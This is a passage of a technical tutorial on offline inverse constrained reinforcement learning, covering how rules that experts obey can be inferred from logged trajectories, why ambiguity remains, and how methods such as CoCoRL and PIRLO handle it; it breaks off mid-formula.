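# Inferring constraints from logged behaviour: offline inverse constrained reinforcement learning

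## What offline constraint inference is and why the usual method needs the environment

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) methods infer the unstated rules that an expert obeys. The learner knows what the expert is trying to achieve and looks for places where the expert achieved less of that goal than it could have, since these suggest a rule. Most ICRL methods guess a rule, train an agent under it, run the agent, compare its behaviour with the expert's, and revise the guess. In the offline version, the learner cannot run an agent and has to infer the rule from a fixed log of past behaviour, some of it from experts and some not.

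*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a cartoon in which two bridges lead towards a goal. An agent trained in a simulator takes the lower bridge because it is quicker. The expert takes the upper bridge because, in the real world, a lion sits on the lower one. An observer who knows that the expert wants to arrive quickly can conclude that something is wrong with the lower bridge, even without knowing about the lion.

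### Rewards, costs and budgets

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much reward as it can over a sequence of decisions. Its standard setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of states $s$, actions $a$, transition probabilities $p(s'\mid s,a)$, a reward $r(s,a)$, a distribution $\mu_0$ over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost $c(s,a)\ge 0$ and a budget $\epsilon\ge 0$, and the agent's problem becomes

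$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\epsilon .$$

A budget above zero makes the constraint soft, meaning the agent may sometimes take actions with positive cost as long as the expected total cost stays within $\epsilon$. If the budget is zero, the constraint is hard: because costs can't be negative, the agent must never visit a state-action pair with positive cost.

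Much of the offline work replaces the policy with its occupancy distribution, the discounted share of time that the policy spends on each state-action pair:

$$\rho^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a\mid\pi).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to one. Total expected reward is then the average of $r$ under $\rho^\pi$, up to a constant factor, and the same goes for cost. A hard constraint becomes the condition $\rho^\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)=0$ for every pair.

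An arbitrary distribution over state-action pairs won't do, though. An agent can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere, and the flow equation expresses this bookkeeping for every state $s$:

$$\sum_a\rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mu_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}\rho(s',a')\,p(s\mid s',a').$$

The left side is the share of time spent in $s$, and the right side is the starts in $s$ plus the arrivals. Any non-negative $\rho$ that satisfies the equation belongs to some policy, which we can recover by dividing $\rho(s,a)$ by the sum of $\rho$ over all actions in $s$. An algorithm can therefore search over distributions instead of policies. However, an offline learner can estimate $p$ only from the logged transitions.

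### From forgone reward to a rule

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The best route to a goal earns a reward of 10 and passes through a state $s^c$. The second-best route earns 9 and avoids $s^c$. The expert always takes the second-best route. If the expert never made mistakes, a single demonstration would prove that some constraint blocks the better route, but several different constraints could do so.

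Real experts do make mistakes, so the inference needs a model of noise. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed one from inverse reinforcement learning, the older problem of inferring a reward from behaviour. Under this maximum-entropy model, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ grows exponentially with its total reward $r(\tau)$, and falls to zero if the trajectory touches the set $C$ of forbidden state-action pairs:

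$$P(\tau\mid C)=\frac{e^{r(\tau)}\,\mathbb{1}[\tau\text{ avoids }C]}{Z(C)},\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\tau'\text{ avoids }C}e^{r(\tau')} .$$

With only the two routes available and no constraint, the expert would choose the route that earns 9 with probability $1/(1+e)$, about 0.27. Five such choices in a row would have a probability of about 0.0014. Forbidding $s^c$ raises that probability to 1. If there were a third route that earned 2 and the expert also ignored it, forbidding it would barely change $Z$, so that constraint would explain almost nothing. The most likely constraint removes as much as possible of what an unconstrained agent would probably have done, without ruling out anything the expert did.

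Taken literally, this rule would forbid every pair that the demonstrations don't contain, which Scobee and Sastry point out is useless. To avoid this, they add one elementary constraint at a time (a single state, action or feature), always choosing the one that removes the most remaining probability, and stop when another constraint no longer brings the predicted behaviour much closer to the demonstrations. On a 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, the procedure found constraints of all three types. It missed a ban on one diagonal move because the move led away from the goal, so hardly any agent would have made it anyway. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The method detected the obstacle but left some of its cells unmarked and added three spurious constraints.

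All this relied on a complete model of the transitions, which the algorithm used to compute how often an unconstrained agent would visit each state. The exponential formula is also exact only when each action has a deterministic outcome. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) removed that restriction by using causal entropy, which measures the randomness in the agent's choices given what it has seen so far and excludes the randomness of the environment. The method still required a known transition model.

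### The term that needs the environment

Nobody can list the forbidden pairs of a robot with continuous joint angles. Anwar and colleagues therefore replaced the list with a neural network $\phi_\theta(s,a)$, whose output lies near 1 for permitted pairs and near 0 for forbidden ones. Write $\phi_\theta(\tau)$ for the product of these outputs along a trajectory, and put it where the indicator was. The average log-likelihood of $N$ expert trajectories is then

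$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[r(\tau_i)+\log\phi_\theta(\tau_i)\big]-\log Z(\theta),\qquad Z(\theta)=\int e^{r(\tau)}\phi_\theta(\tau)\,d\tau .$$

To improve the constraint, differentiate with respect to $\theta$. The rewards of the expert trajectories drop out. For the partition function $Z$, use the identity $\nabla\phi=\phi\,\nabla\log\phi$:

$$\nabla_\theta\log Z(\theta)=\int\frac{e^{r(\tau)}\phi_\theta(\tau)}{Z(\theta)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\phi_\theta(\tau)\,d\tau=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\phi_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

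The fraction inside the integral is the maximum-entropy probability of $\tau$ under the current constraint, so the integral is an average over the trajectories of the matching policy, $\pi_\theta$. Altogether,

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta\log\phi_\theta(\tau_i)}_{\text{expert term}}\;-\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\phi_\theta(\tau)\big]}_{\text{policy term}} .$$

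The expert term raises $\phi$ on what the expert did, while the policy term lowers it on what a reward-seeking agent would do under the current guess at the constraints. The two terms cancel where the expert and agent behave alike, and $\phi$ falls where the agent goes but the expert doesn't.

A log of expert trajectories is enough to compute the expert term but not the policy term, which is an average over the current policy's trajectories. Each change to the constraint changes the policy and therefore those trajectories. In the two-route example, $\phi$ starts at 1 everywhere and the agent takes the better route 73% of the time. Once $\phi$ on that route has dropped to 0.1, the agent takes it about 21% of the time.

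The standard algorithm trains a policy to maximise reward under the current constraint, runs that policy, estimates the policy term from the resulting trajectories, updates $\phi$, and repeats. (Anwar and colleagues trained the policy with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, plus a penalty weight that rises while the policy exceeds its budget.) The survey by Liu and colleagues illustrates this loop on a grid. The agent first heads straight for the goal, and the learner forbids the stretch that the expert avoided. Then the agent finds a detour that the expert also avoided, and the learner forbids that too. Each round requires new behaviour from the agent. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) uses the same gradient and states that the trajectories in the policy term come from executing the policy. In the bridge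 example, executing the policy could send the agent towards the lion.

The loop works in simulation. Anwar and colleagues tested it on two simulated robots, a two-legged "HalfCheetah" and a four-legged "Ant". The hidden rule for both was to stay out of the region $x<-3$. The trained agents reached the expert's level of reward using 10 expert trajectories for the HalfCheetah and 45 for the Ant, with the rest of the evidence coming from the simulator.

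The policy term is needed because without it nothing pushes $\phi$ down, and the network ends up permitting everything. Replacing it with the non-expert part of a log turns constraint inference into ordinary classification of expert against non-expert behaviour, and the classifier will mark clumsy but harmless actions as forbidden. Anwar and colleagues ran a related baseline, a classifier trained to separate expert trajectories from those of an unconstrained agent, and it did much worse than the full method. When they transferred its constraint to other robots, the robots broke no rules but earned less reward than agents trained with no constraint at all, which suggests that the learned constraint was far too strict. A mixed log would probably be harder still, since many of its non-expert trajectories earn little reward.

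A third shortcut is to reuse old trajectories. To save time, Anwar and colleagues kept samples from an earlier policy between training rounds and weighted each step by $\phi_\theta/\phi_{\bar\theta}$, the ratio of the new network's output to the old one's. The ratio is this simple only because the earlier policy was a maximum-entropy policy for the same reward, so the reward terms cancel. Human drivers and machine operators didn't generate their logs that way, so the correct weights would depend on the unknown policy behind the data. Even in simulation, the researchers had to stop reusing samples once the old and new policies differed too much.

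Offline methods differ mainly in what they use in place of the policy term. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes an approach to inferring rewards that estimates the transitions from the log and solves for the policy in that estimated model, with a penalty for relying on actions the log covers poorly. *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) introduced ICSDICE, which estimates higher-reward behaviour from the log itself. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses a learned model to generate higher-reward variations on the expert's trajectories.

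### Why learning a policy from a log is hard

Each of these substitutes has to answer some version of the question that offline reinforcement learning asks: how would a policy do if nobody can try it out? Many algorithms answer with a value function $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. They train $Q$ towards the target

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

known as a Bellman backup, where $s'$ is the next state in the log. The maximum runs over all actions $a'$, including ones that the log never shows in $s'$. For those, $Q$ is a guess. Suppose three actions are each truly worth 5, the log covers only one of them, and the network guesses 3 and 8 for the others. The target uses the 8. Errors in both directions may be equally common, but the maximum selects the ones that are too high.

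The inflated estimate then enters the targets of earlier states and spreads the error, as *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) explains. The error can also reinforce itself, because the overestimate leads the policy to choose the bad action more often, according to *SMAC* (2026). An online agent would try the action, collect 5 and lower its estimate, but an offline agent can't try it, so the error goes uncorrected. Researchers call this extrapolation error.

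In constraint inference, errors in estimated value also produce false constraints. If the policy pursues a reward that doesn't exist, the expert will not have done the same, and the gradient above will push the learned constraint towards forbidding that behaviour.

There are three usual remedies, and all of them make the policy more cautious about actions outside the log.

- **Value penalties** push down the estimates for unlogged actions. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, define the resulting pessimistic value function as a lower bound on the true one.
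- **Staying near the logged policy** means penalising or forbidding actions that differ from those in the data, whatever their estimated value.
- **Reweighting logged data** is the approach of distribution correction estimation (DICE). It learns a ratio $w(s,a)=\rho^\pi(s,a)/\rho^O(s,a)$ between the occupancy of the policy of interest and that of the log, $\rho^O$. The average of any quantity under the policy then equals its average over the log with weights $w$. Where the log has no data, there is nothing to reweight.

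Reweighting methods usually start from an objective of this form, which the survey by Liu and colleagues gives for the offline problem:

$$\max_{\rho\ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}_\rho[r(s,a)]-\beta\,D_f(\rho\,\|\,\rho^O)\quad\text{subject to the flow equation and }\rho(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le 0 .$$

Here $D_f$ is an f-divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another by averaging a convex function $f$ of their ratio, $D_f(\rho\|\rho^O)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho^O}[f(\rho/\rho^O)]$ with $f(1)=0$. Choosing $f(x)=x\log x$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is infinite if $\rho$ puts any weight where the log has none. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the log.

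*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this kind of conservatism the dominant design principle of the field. In constraint inference, the learner infers constraints that don't exist if there is too little conservatism, but too much makes the policy copy the log. Comparing that policy with the expert then shows how experts differ from the average logged agent, rather than what they refuse to do even when it would earn more reward.

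### What goes in and what comes out

An offline learner starts with a log of transitions $(s,a,r,s')$ and labels showing which trajectories came from experts. The method assumes that the experts were close to optimal and obeyed the constraint. The other trajectories may be poor, unsafe or both. The log usually includes the reward $r$. Without it, many combinations of reward and constraint could explain the same demonstrations, as Liu and colleagues note in their benchmark paper.

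The main output is a cost function $\hat c$, often with a policy that respects it. The survey counts $\hat c$ as a solution if the best policy under $\hat c$ reproduces the expert's occupancy distribution. A penalty on the reward could reproduce the expert just as well, but it may fail to keep the agent out of forbidden states when rewards change. In the two-route example, a penalty of 1.5 on $s^c$ lowers the reward of the route through it from 10 to 8.5, so the agent takes the safe route, which has a reward of 9, as the expert did. If the safe route's reward then drops to 8, the agent with the penalty goes through $s^c$, while an agent with the constraint still avoids it.

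Offline inference matters most where an agent cannot learn by trial and error. Anwar and colleagues ended their paper by proposing it for plant controllers, for which even a basic simulator is hard to build. Zhang and colleagues intend it for driving and warehouse work. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists medical decisions among the uses of offline learning, and describes these uses in general as cases where exploration is "expensive, dangerous, slow, or ethically impossible".

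Offline inference can still involve danger, however. Zhang and colleagues object that the non-expert data in methods such as ICSDICE must come from policies that nobody has shown to be safe, and that collecting this data can itself be difficult or dangerous. The approach suits settings that already have records of people's mistakes.

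## What a log can and cannot reveal about a constraint

An offline learner cannot collect another trajectory to resolve an ambiguity in the log. Before choosing a method, it is therefore useful to estimate roughly how many different constraints would explain the expert's behaviour equally well. If there is only one, any sound method should find it, but if there are many, the constraint inferred will depend on the method's built-in biases.

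### Counting the constraints that fit

Suppose that four routes lead from a start to a goal and meet nowhere in between.

| Route | Reward | Cells on the way |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | a1, a2 |
| B | 9 | b |
| C (the expert's choice) | 7 | c |
| D | 5 | d |

The constraint is hard, so it is a set of forbidden cells, and a route is open only if it avoids all of them. We assume for now that the expert always takes the best open route. A forbidden set then fits the evidence if it leaves C open and closes every known route that earns more than 7. Cell c must be permitted, which leaves four undecided cells and $2^4=16$ candidate sets. The number of candidates that fit the evidence depends on the log.

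- **The log shows all four routes and their rewards.** Something must close A: a1, a2 or both, which makes three possibilities. Only b can close B. The expert would have ignored D in any case, so d can be permitted or forbidden. The count is $3\times1\times2=6$.
- **B is missing.** The learner knows that cell b exists but not where it leads. Nothing now forces b to be forbidden, and the count is $3\times2\times2=12$.
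- **The log shows only C.** All four cells are free to be either, and the count is 16.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, did the same kind of counting on a 5-by-5 grid with a hidden U-shaped obstacle, where the demonstrator took the shortest permitted path. The grid has $2^{25}$ possible sets of forbidden cells, about 34 million. Ruling out only the sets that would have blocked a demonstration left 262,144 after one demonstration and 256 after four. When they also required every shorter path to hit at least one forbidden cell, the counts fell to 11,648 and 3. They could list the shorter paths because they knew how the grid worked, whereas an offline learner has to find them in the log.

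### Where the ambiguity comes from

Removing B from the log doubled the count, and only data about B can halve it again. The log doesn't have to contain a complete run of the route, because the flow equation applies to single transitions. A learner can join a trajectory that covers the first half to another that covers the second, but it needs the rewards as well as the transitions.

Learning a policy offline requires less data coverage than inferring a constraint. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Hong and Tewari, 2025) studies how to find a good policy when the costs are already known. It requires the log to cover only what an optimal policy $\pi^*$ does, which means that the ratio $\rho^{\pi^*}(s,a)/\rho^O(s,a)$ must stay below a fixed bound. A log of C alone meets this condition, and a learner who knew the rule could learn to follow C from it. But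 the same log is consistent with all 16 forbidden sets. To infer the rule, a learner also needs coverage of the higher-reward routes that the expert avoided.

For route D, however, more data of the same kind can't settle whether d is forbidden, because an optimal expert would never take D either way. A noise model can appear to settle it, but only by assuming how often experts make mistakes. Under the maximum-entropy model from the previous section, with A and B closed and D open, the expert takes C with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})\approx0.88$. Twenty choices of C in a row then have a probability of about 0.08, and a maximum-likelihood learner will begin to favour a constraint on d. If the expert is really twice as sensitive to reward as the model assumes, the probability of those 20 choices is 0.70, and they give little reason to infer a constraint.

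The learner can know that A is closed without knowing whether a1, a2 or both are forbidden. The last three sets in the 5-by-5 grid remained for the same reason. At least one of two uncertain cells was forbidden, but no task had a shorter path through just one of them. Chou and colleagues reduce this problem by looking for alternatives that earn more than a demonstration and differ from it in a single cell, which must then be forbidden. Suppose the log of our four routes also contained a detour that passes through a1, avoids a2, otherwise uses only cells known to be safe, and earns 8, and that the expert refused it. Then a1 is forbidden, and the number of possible constraint sets drops from six to four, with a2 and d still undecided.

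Near misses can identify only states close to the edge of the forbidden region. A theorem in the same paper shows that if no step is longer than $\Delta x$, every state that can be proved forbidden lies within $\Delta x$ of that edge. A trajectory that goes deeper must first pass through other forbidden states, and any of those could be why the expert avoided it.

Some of this ambiguity would remain after any number of safe demonstrations. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, consider a driver who must not hit a tree. A car that is too fast and too close to stop will hit the tree, even though it hasn't yet. Control engineers call the set of states from which failure is inevitable the backward reachable tube. The researchers prove that an expert who avoids only the tree and an expert who avoids the whole tube have the same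 optimal policies, so safe demonstrations cannot show which rule the expert follows. If a1 is a slope that always carries the agent into a2, experts will avoid a1 even if only a2 is harmful.

The tube also depends on the vehicle, and better brakes shrink it. A constraint learned from heavy trucks may be too strict for cars, and one learned from cars could be dangerous for trucks. A log that pools trucks and cars mixes two different tubes.

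Finally, all these counts assumed that the expert always takes the best open route. If the expert may fall short of that route by up to 2 units of reward, B could be open, since it earns only 2 more than C, but A must still be closed, since it earns 3 more. With all four routes in the log, the count then rises from 6 to $3\times2\times2=12$. With a tolerance of 3 units, A may be open too and all 16 sets fit, just as they would if the log had contained only C.

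Chou and colleagues handle a known tolerance in much the same way. If a demonstration's cost is at most $1+\delta$ times the optimum, they conclude that an alternative violates the constraint only if its cost is less than $1/(1+\delta)$ times the demonstration's. For human drivers in a simulator, they counted alternatives below 90% of the demonstrated cost as certainly unsafe, and gave those between 90% and 100% a probability of being unsafe that fell steadily from one to zero. The resulting obstacle map had a larger error than those from their tests with optimal demonstrations.

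### How little absence proves

It is tempting to treat every route that never appears in the expert data as forbidden. But if experts take a permitted route with probability $p$, then $n$ independent trajectories will all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a route that experts take 1% of the time and a log of 200 trajectories,

$$0.99^{200}\approx 0.13 .$$

If a site had 50 such routes, about seven harmless routes would be missing from its log. Reducing the chance of missing a given route to below 5% requires $\ln 0.05/\ln 0.99$ trajectories, or about 300. For a route that experts take once in a thousand trips, it requires about 3,000.

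Real trajectories are rarely independent. If three drivers recorded all 200 trajectories, the log may show three people's habits, and the effective sample size could be closer to 3 than to 200.

A route's absence from the log is stronger evidence of a constraint when that route would have earned more reward. If only A and C were open, the maximum-entropy expert would choose C with probability $1/(1+e^3)$, or about 0.05. A single trajectory along C is therefore stronger evidence against A than 200 trajectories are against a route that experts seldom use. An audit should consider how much reward each missing route would have brought, as well as counting visits.

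### Reporting every answer that fits

A learner could report every constraint that fits the log instead of picking one. The theory for this is more developed in inverse reinforcement learning, where the feasible reward set contains every reward function under which the expert's policy is optimal. This set always includes useless members, such as a reward of zero everywhere, which makes any policy optimal. The corresponding useless constraint bans everything except the expert's route, and it is included in all three counts above.

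Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, worked out what becomes of the feasible set when the learner has only a log. With partial coverage, they prove, even infinite data cannot pin it down, because the value of an untried action depends on transitions that the log never shows. They therefore bracket it. Let $[p]$ be all the transition models that agree with the true model $p$ wherever the log has data, and let $\mathcal R_{p'}$ be the feasible set if $p'$ were the true model. Then

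$$\mathcal R^{\cap}=\bigcap_{p'\in[p]}\mathcal R_{p'}\ \subseteq\ \mathcal R_p\ \subseteq\ \bigcup_{p'\in[p]}\mathcal R_{p'}=\mathcal R^{\cup}.$$

The inner set $\mathcal R^{\cap}$ contains the rewards that explain the expert's behaviour whatever the unseen transitions are, and the outer set $\mathcal R^{\cup}$ contains those that explain it under at least one possible version of them. These are the tightest inner and outer sets that any log with the same coverage can support.

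The same construction also works for constraints on the four routes. When B is missing, six forbidden sets fit if b leads to a route worth more than 7, and twelve fit if it leads to something worse. The inner set contains the six that fit in either case, all of which forbid b, and the outer set contains all twelve. If the log shows only C and the learner does not know how the other cells connect, the only forbidden set certain to explain the expert is the one that bans all four.

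A finite log leaves even the transitions it does contain uncertain. The algorithm that Lazzati and colleagues propose for this case, PIRLO, builds a confidence set of plausible transition models. It keeps a reward in the inner set only if the expert is optimal under the least favourable models, and removes a reward from the outer set only if the expert fails to be optimal under the most favourable ones. This is what "pessimism" means in their paper, and it guarantees that

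$$P\big(\widehat{\mathcal R}^{\cap}\subseteq\mathcal R_p\subseteq\widehat{\mathcal R}^{\cup}\big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

An algorithm could satisfy this by returning an empty inner set and an outer set that contains everything, so the researchers also prove that both estimates approach their targets as the data grows. The guarantee adds a term to the bound on the number of non-expert trajectories, and that term grows with the sixth power of the length of the task. Any candidate reward can then be classified as feasible, infeasible or undecided. This pessimism guards against wrong claims about which rewards fit. Unlike policy conservatism, it doesn't keep a trained policy near the logged data.

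Lazzati and colleagues also show that when the log holds only a deterministic expert's trajectories, every reward in the inner set gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative in the same state. The learner can therefore never be sure that the expert gave up immediate reward for more later, and it ends up close to copying the expert. Knowing where one alternative action leads lifts the restriction for that action, provided that it leads somewhere different from the expert's action.

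One obstacle to applying reward-learning methods to constraints is the default value for missing data. Kim, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human*, use linear programming to estimate a feasible reward set, and their method assigns a reward of zero to every state-action pair missing from the expert data. Zero is a fairly neutral reward, but a cost of zero means "permitted", so using the same default for costs would permit every unseen state-action pair.

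Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, directly define a feasible set for costs. They use the reward advantage of an action, which is how much more reward the agent would collect by taking that action once and then behaving like the expert. For a hard constraint, a feasible cost is positive on non-expert actions with a positive advantage and zero on all others. In the example, ignoring discounting, entering a1 has an advantage of 3, entering b has 2 and entering d has −2, so a1 and b receive a cost and d does not. The definition builds in minimality, which settles the question of D by convention.

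The error in an estimated cost depends on the error in the advantages, which depends on the transitions that follow the refused actions. Yue and colleagues get those transitions by exploring the environment, which an offline learner cannot do. Neither paper proves that a fixed log can bracket the feasible costs the way PIRLO brackets rewards.

Soft constraints make the transfer harder still. Suppose A and B each cost 1 per trip, C and D cost nothing, and the budget is 0.2. The best policy takes A on 20% of trips and C on the rest, for an average reward of 7.6. The expert data now contains A even though the constraint restricts it, so a learner that treats everything in the expert data as free of cost will get A's cost wrong. Yue and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that an expert under a soft constraint is deterministic, but the expert in this example is not.

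### Permitting or forbidding what the log leaves undecided

A learner that has to return a single constraint needs a rule for the undecided cells. Most ICRL methods choose the minimal constraint. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, the version for finite state spaces maximises

$$\log P(\text{trajectories that } C \text{ rules out})-\alpha\,|C| ,$$

where $C$ is now the forbidden set, the probability is that of an agent with no constraint, and $\alpha$ is the price of each forbidden pair. With all four routes in the log, the minimal constraint is {a1, b} or {a2, b}, and the data doesn't favour either.

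Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, start from the opposite end and treat behaviour as unsafe unless the demonstrations prove otherwise. Their method, CoCoRL, describes each policy by its expected feature totals $f(\pi)$, such as time spent speeding or close to another car, and assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of features, $\phi^\top f(\pi)$, with a budget $\epsilon$. The weights and the budget are unknown, but every demonstrated policy $\pi_i$ stays within budget. Take any average of the demonstrated features, with weights $\lambda_i\ge0$ that add up to 1:

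$$\phi^\top\sum_i\lambda_i f(\pi_i)=\sum_i\lambda_i\,\phi^\top f(\pi_i)\le\epsilon .$$

Any policy whose features lie in the convex hull of the demonstrated ones (the set of all their weighted averages) is safe, whatever $\phi$ and $\epsilon$ are. The researchers also prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe, because for any policy outside the hull, some combination of rewards and costs would make all the experts optimal and that policy unsafe.

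The proof of safety requires only that the demonstrations be safe. It doesn't use the reward or assume that the experts are optimal, which removes one source of ambiguity. But the method also rules out any behaviour it can't prove safe. With the cells as features and C as the only demonstration, the hull is a single point, so the agent is only allowed to repeat C.

Six forbidden sets fit the full log. Depending on which is the true rule, the minimal constraint {a1, b} leaves a forbidden cell open in five of the six cases, and banning everything unseen forbids a harmless cell in five of the six. Neither mistake matters on the original task, because both agents take C. But if the true rule is {a2, b} and a new task offers a good route through a2 alone, the agent with the minimal constraint will break the rule. If B was missing from the log, the minimal constraint doesn't include b, and an agent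 that later discovers B will take it for the reward of 9. If something blocks C, the agent that avoids everything unseen has no route left, even if D is allowed.

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL on 10-by-10 grids with limits on how often the agent could visit certain cells. Over 100 random seeds, it consistently returned safe policies, and with more demonstrations its reward approached the highest a safe policy could earn. None of the methods they adapted from inverse reinforcement learning produced safe policies. At a simulated road junction, CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards. When the search found no policy inside the hull, the car defaulted to waiting before the junction, which was safe but earned no reward.

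Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) object in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that such an agent can only repeat what experts have already done and may do very badly on a new task. This is almost exactly right when the reward is also a weighted sum of the features, because the best point of a hull is then always at a corner, and every corner is a demonstrated policy. In the grids, a baseline that picked the best demonstrated policy matched CoCoRL until the environment changed. The junction test is more encouraging, because CoCoRL learned from cars turning left and right and then drove straight across safely. The baseline had no suitable demonstration to copy and did much worse.

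### Several tasks under one constraint

Demonstrations of other tasks can narrow down the constraint when more demonstrations of the same task cannot. The example again starts with six possible forbidden sets, and the true constraint is the same in every task. In a second task, D has the highest reward. If the expert takes D, d is permitted; if the expert refuses, d is forbidden. Either result reduces the six sets to three. In a third task, the agent starts beside a2, and the best route uses a2 but not a1. If the expert takes that route, a2 is permitted, so a1 must be forbidden and only one set is left. If the expert refuses, a2 is forbidden, a1 remains undecided, and two sets are left.

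Kim, Swamy and colleagues built a learner on this principle. It searches for a single constraint that separates the experts from reward-seeking agents on all the tasks. They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze with hidden walls, using expert data for 10 combinations of start and goal. The learner approximately recovered the walls. A network trained on one task inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training 10 separate networks and averaging their outputs, or taking the maximum, didn't work either, so the benefit came from fitting one constraint to all the data at once.

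Identifying the constraint completely can take experts from many tasks. If every expert uses up the same budget, then the total cost $\langle\rho_i,c\rangle$ is the same for every expert $i$, so any two experts' occupancy distributions satisfy $\langle\rho_i-\rho_j,c\rangle=0$. Each new expert adds an equation of this kind. To determine $c$ up to scale, Kim, Swamy and colleagues require as many distinct optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, none of them a mixture of the others. A grid of 25 cells with four actions would need 100 experts.

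They consider that goal too strong and prove a weaker result. If the tasks are random draws from some distribution, the number of tasks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, and with the square of the task length divided by the permitted error. With that many tasks, an agent trained under the learned constraint will on average be about as safe as the experts on new tasks from the same distribution, but it could still fail badly on a rare one.

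Many logs already have this variety, since the drivers of one fleet go to different places. But the learner must be given the task for each trajectory and the reward the expert was pursuing. The method of Kim, Swamy and colleagues also isn't offline, because its learner trained new policies in the simulator in every round, though it wasn't given the true walls. The methods in this section differ widely in what they need besides demonstrations.

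| Method | Must know | Needs during learning | Undecided behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scobee and Sastry | Reward and transitions | The known model only | Permits it |
| Chou and colleagues | Reward and transitions | Alternatives sampled from the known model | Can report it as undecided |
| Lazzati and colleagues (rewards only) | Which data is the expert's | The log only | Reports it as undecided |
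| Lindner and colleagues | Features that determine the cost | The log for the safe set, a simulator for the policy | Forbids it |
| Kim, Swamy and colleagues | Reward of each task | New policies run in the environment | Depends on the constraint class |
| Yue and colleagues | Reward | Exploration of the environment | Permits it |

### Running the audit

For a small, discrete problem, the audit can be exact. Chou and colleagues assume that each cell in turn is permitted and use a solver to check whether any forbidden set still fits the log. If none does, the cell must be forbidden. On the full four-route log, this test shows that b is forbidden but leaves a1, a2 and d undecided. Without B in the log, it shows no single cell to be forbidden, and the learner knows for certain only that a1 or a2 is.

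In a continuous problem nobody can test every cell, but an analyst can run a rougher version of the test by grouping trajectories by task and starting conditions and finding the non-expert behaviour that earned more reward than the expert did. If the constraint is hard and the expert is optimal, only this behaviour shows that something is forbidden. The comparison should use averages over similar trajectories, because in a random environment a single high total may be luck. Since the expert might plausibly have fallen short of the best reward, the analyst should then count only behaviour that beats the expert by more than that shortfall. For example, if the expert could be 10% short of the best and the higher-reward trajectories earn only 5% more than the expert, they are not evidence of a constraint.

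If plenty of higher-reward behaviour remains in the log, a method can reweight the log to get evidence about the constraint. If none remains, the evidence has to come from another source, such as labels that people add to the trajectories or synthetic examples of unsafe behaviour.

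## Replacing the inner loop with offline inverse reinforcement learning

The simplest way to infer constraints offline is to treat the constraint as a change to the reward. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this inverse reward correction. The learner already knows the task reward $r$, so it looks for a correction $\Delta r$ that makes the expert's behaviour the best way to collect $r+\Delta r$. A large negative correction on a state-action pair suggests that a rule forbids it. Some inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods, which infer rewards from behaviour, already work from a fixed log.

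### From three levels to two

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when a correction gives the same answer as ICRL. They start from a formulation by Kim, Swamy and colleagues. Write $J(\pi,f)$ for the expected total of $f$ under policy $\pi$, and $\pi_E$ for the expert's policy. Constraint inference is then the problem

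$$\max_{c\in\mathcal F}\ \max_{\lambda\ge0}\ \min_{\pi}\ \big[J(\pi_E,\,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,\,r-\lambda c)\big].$$

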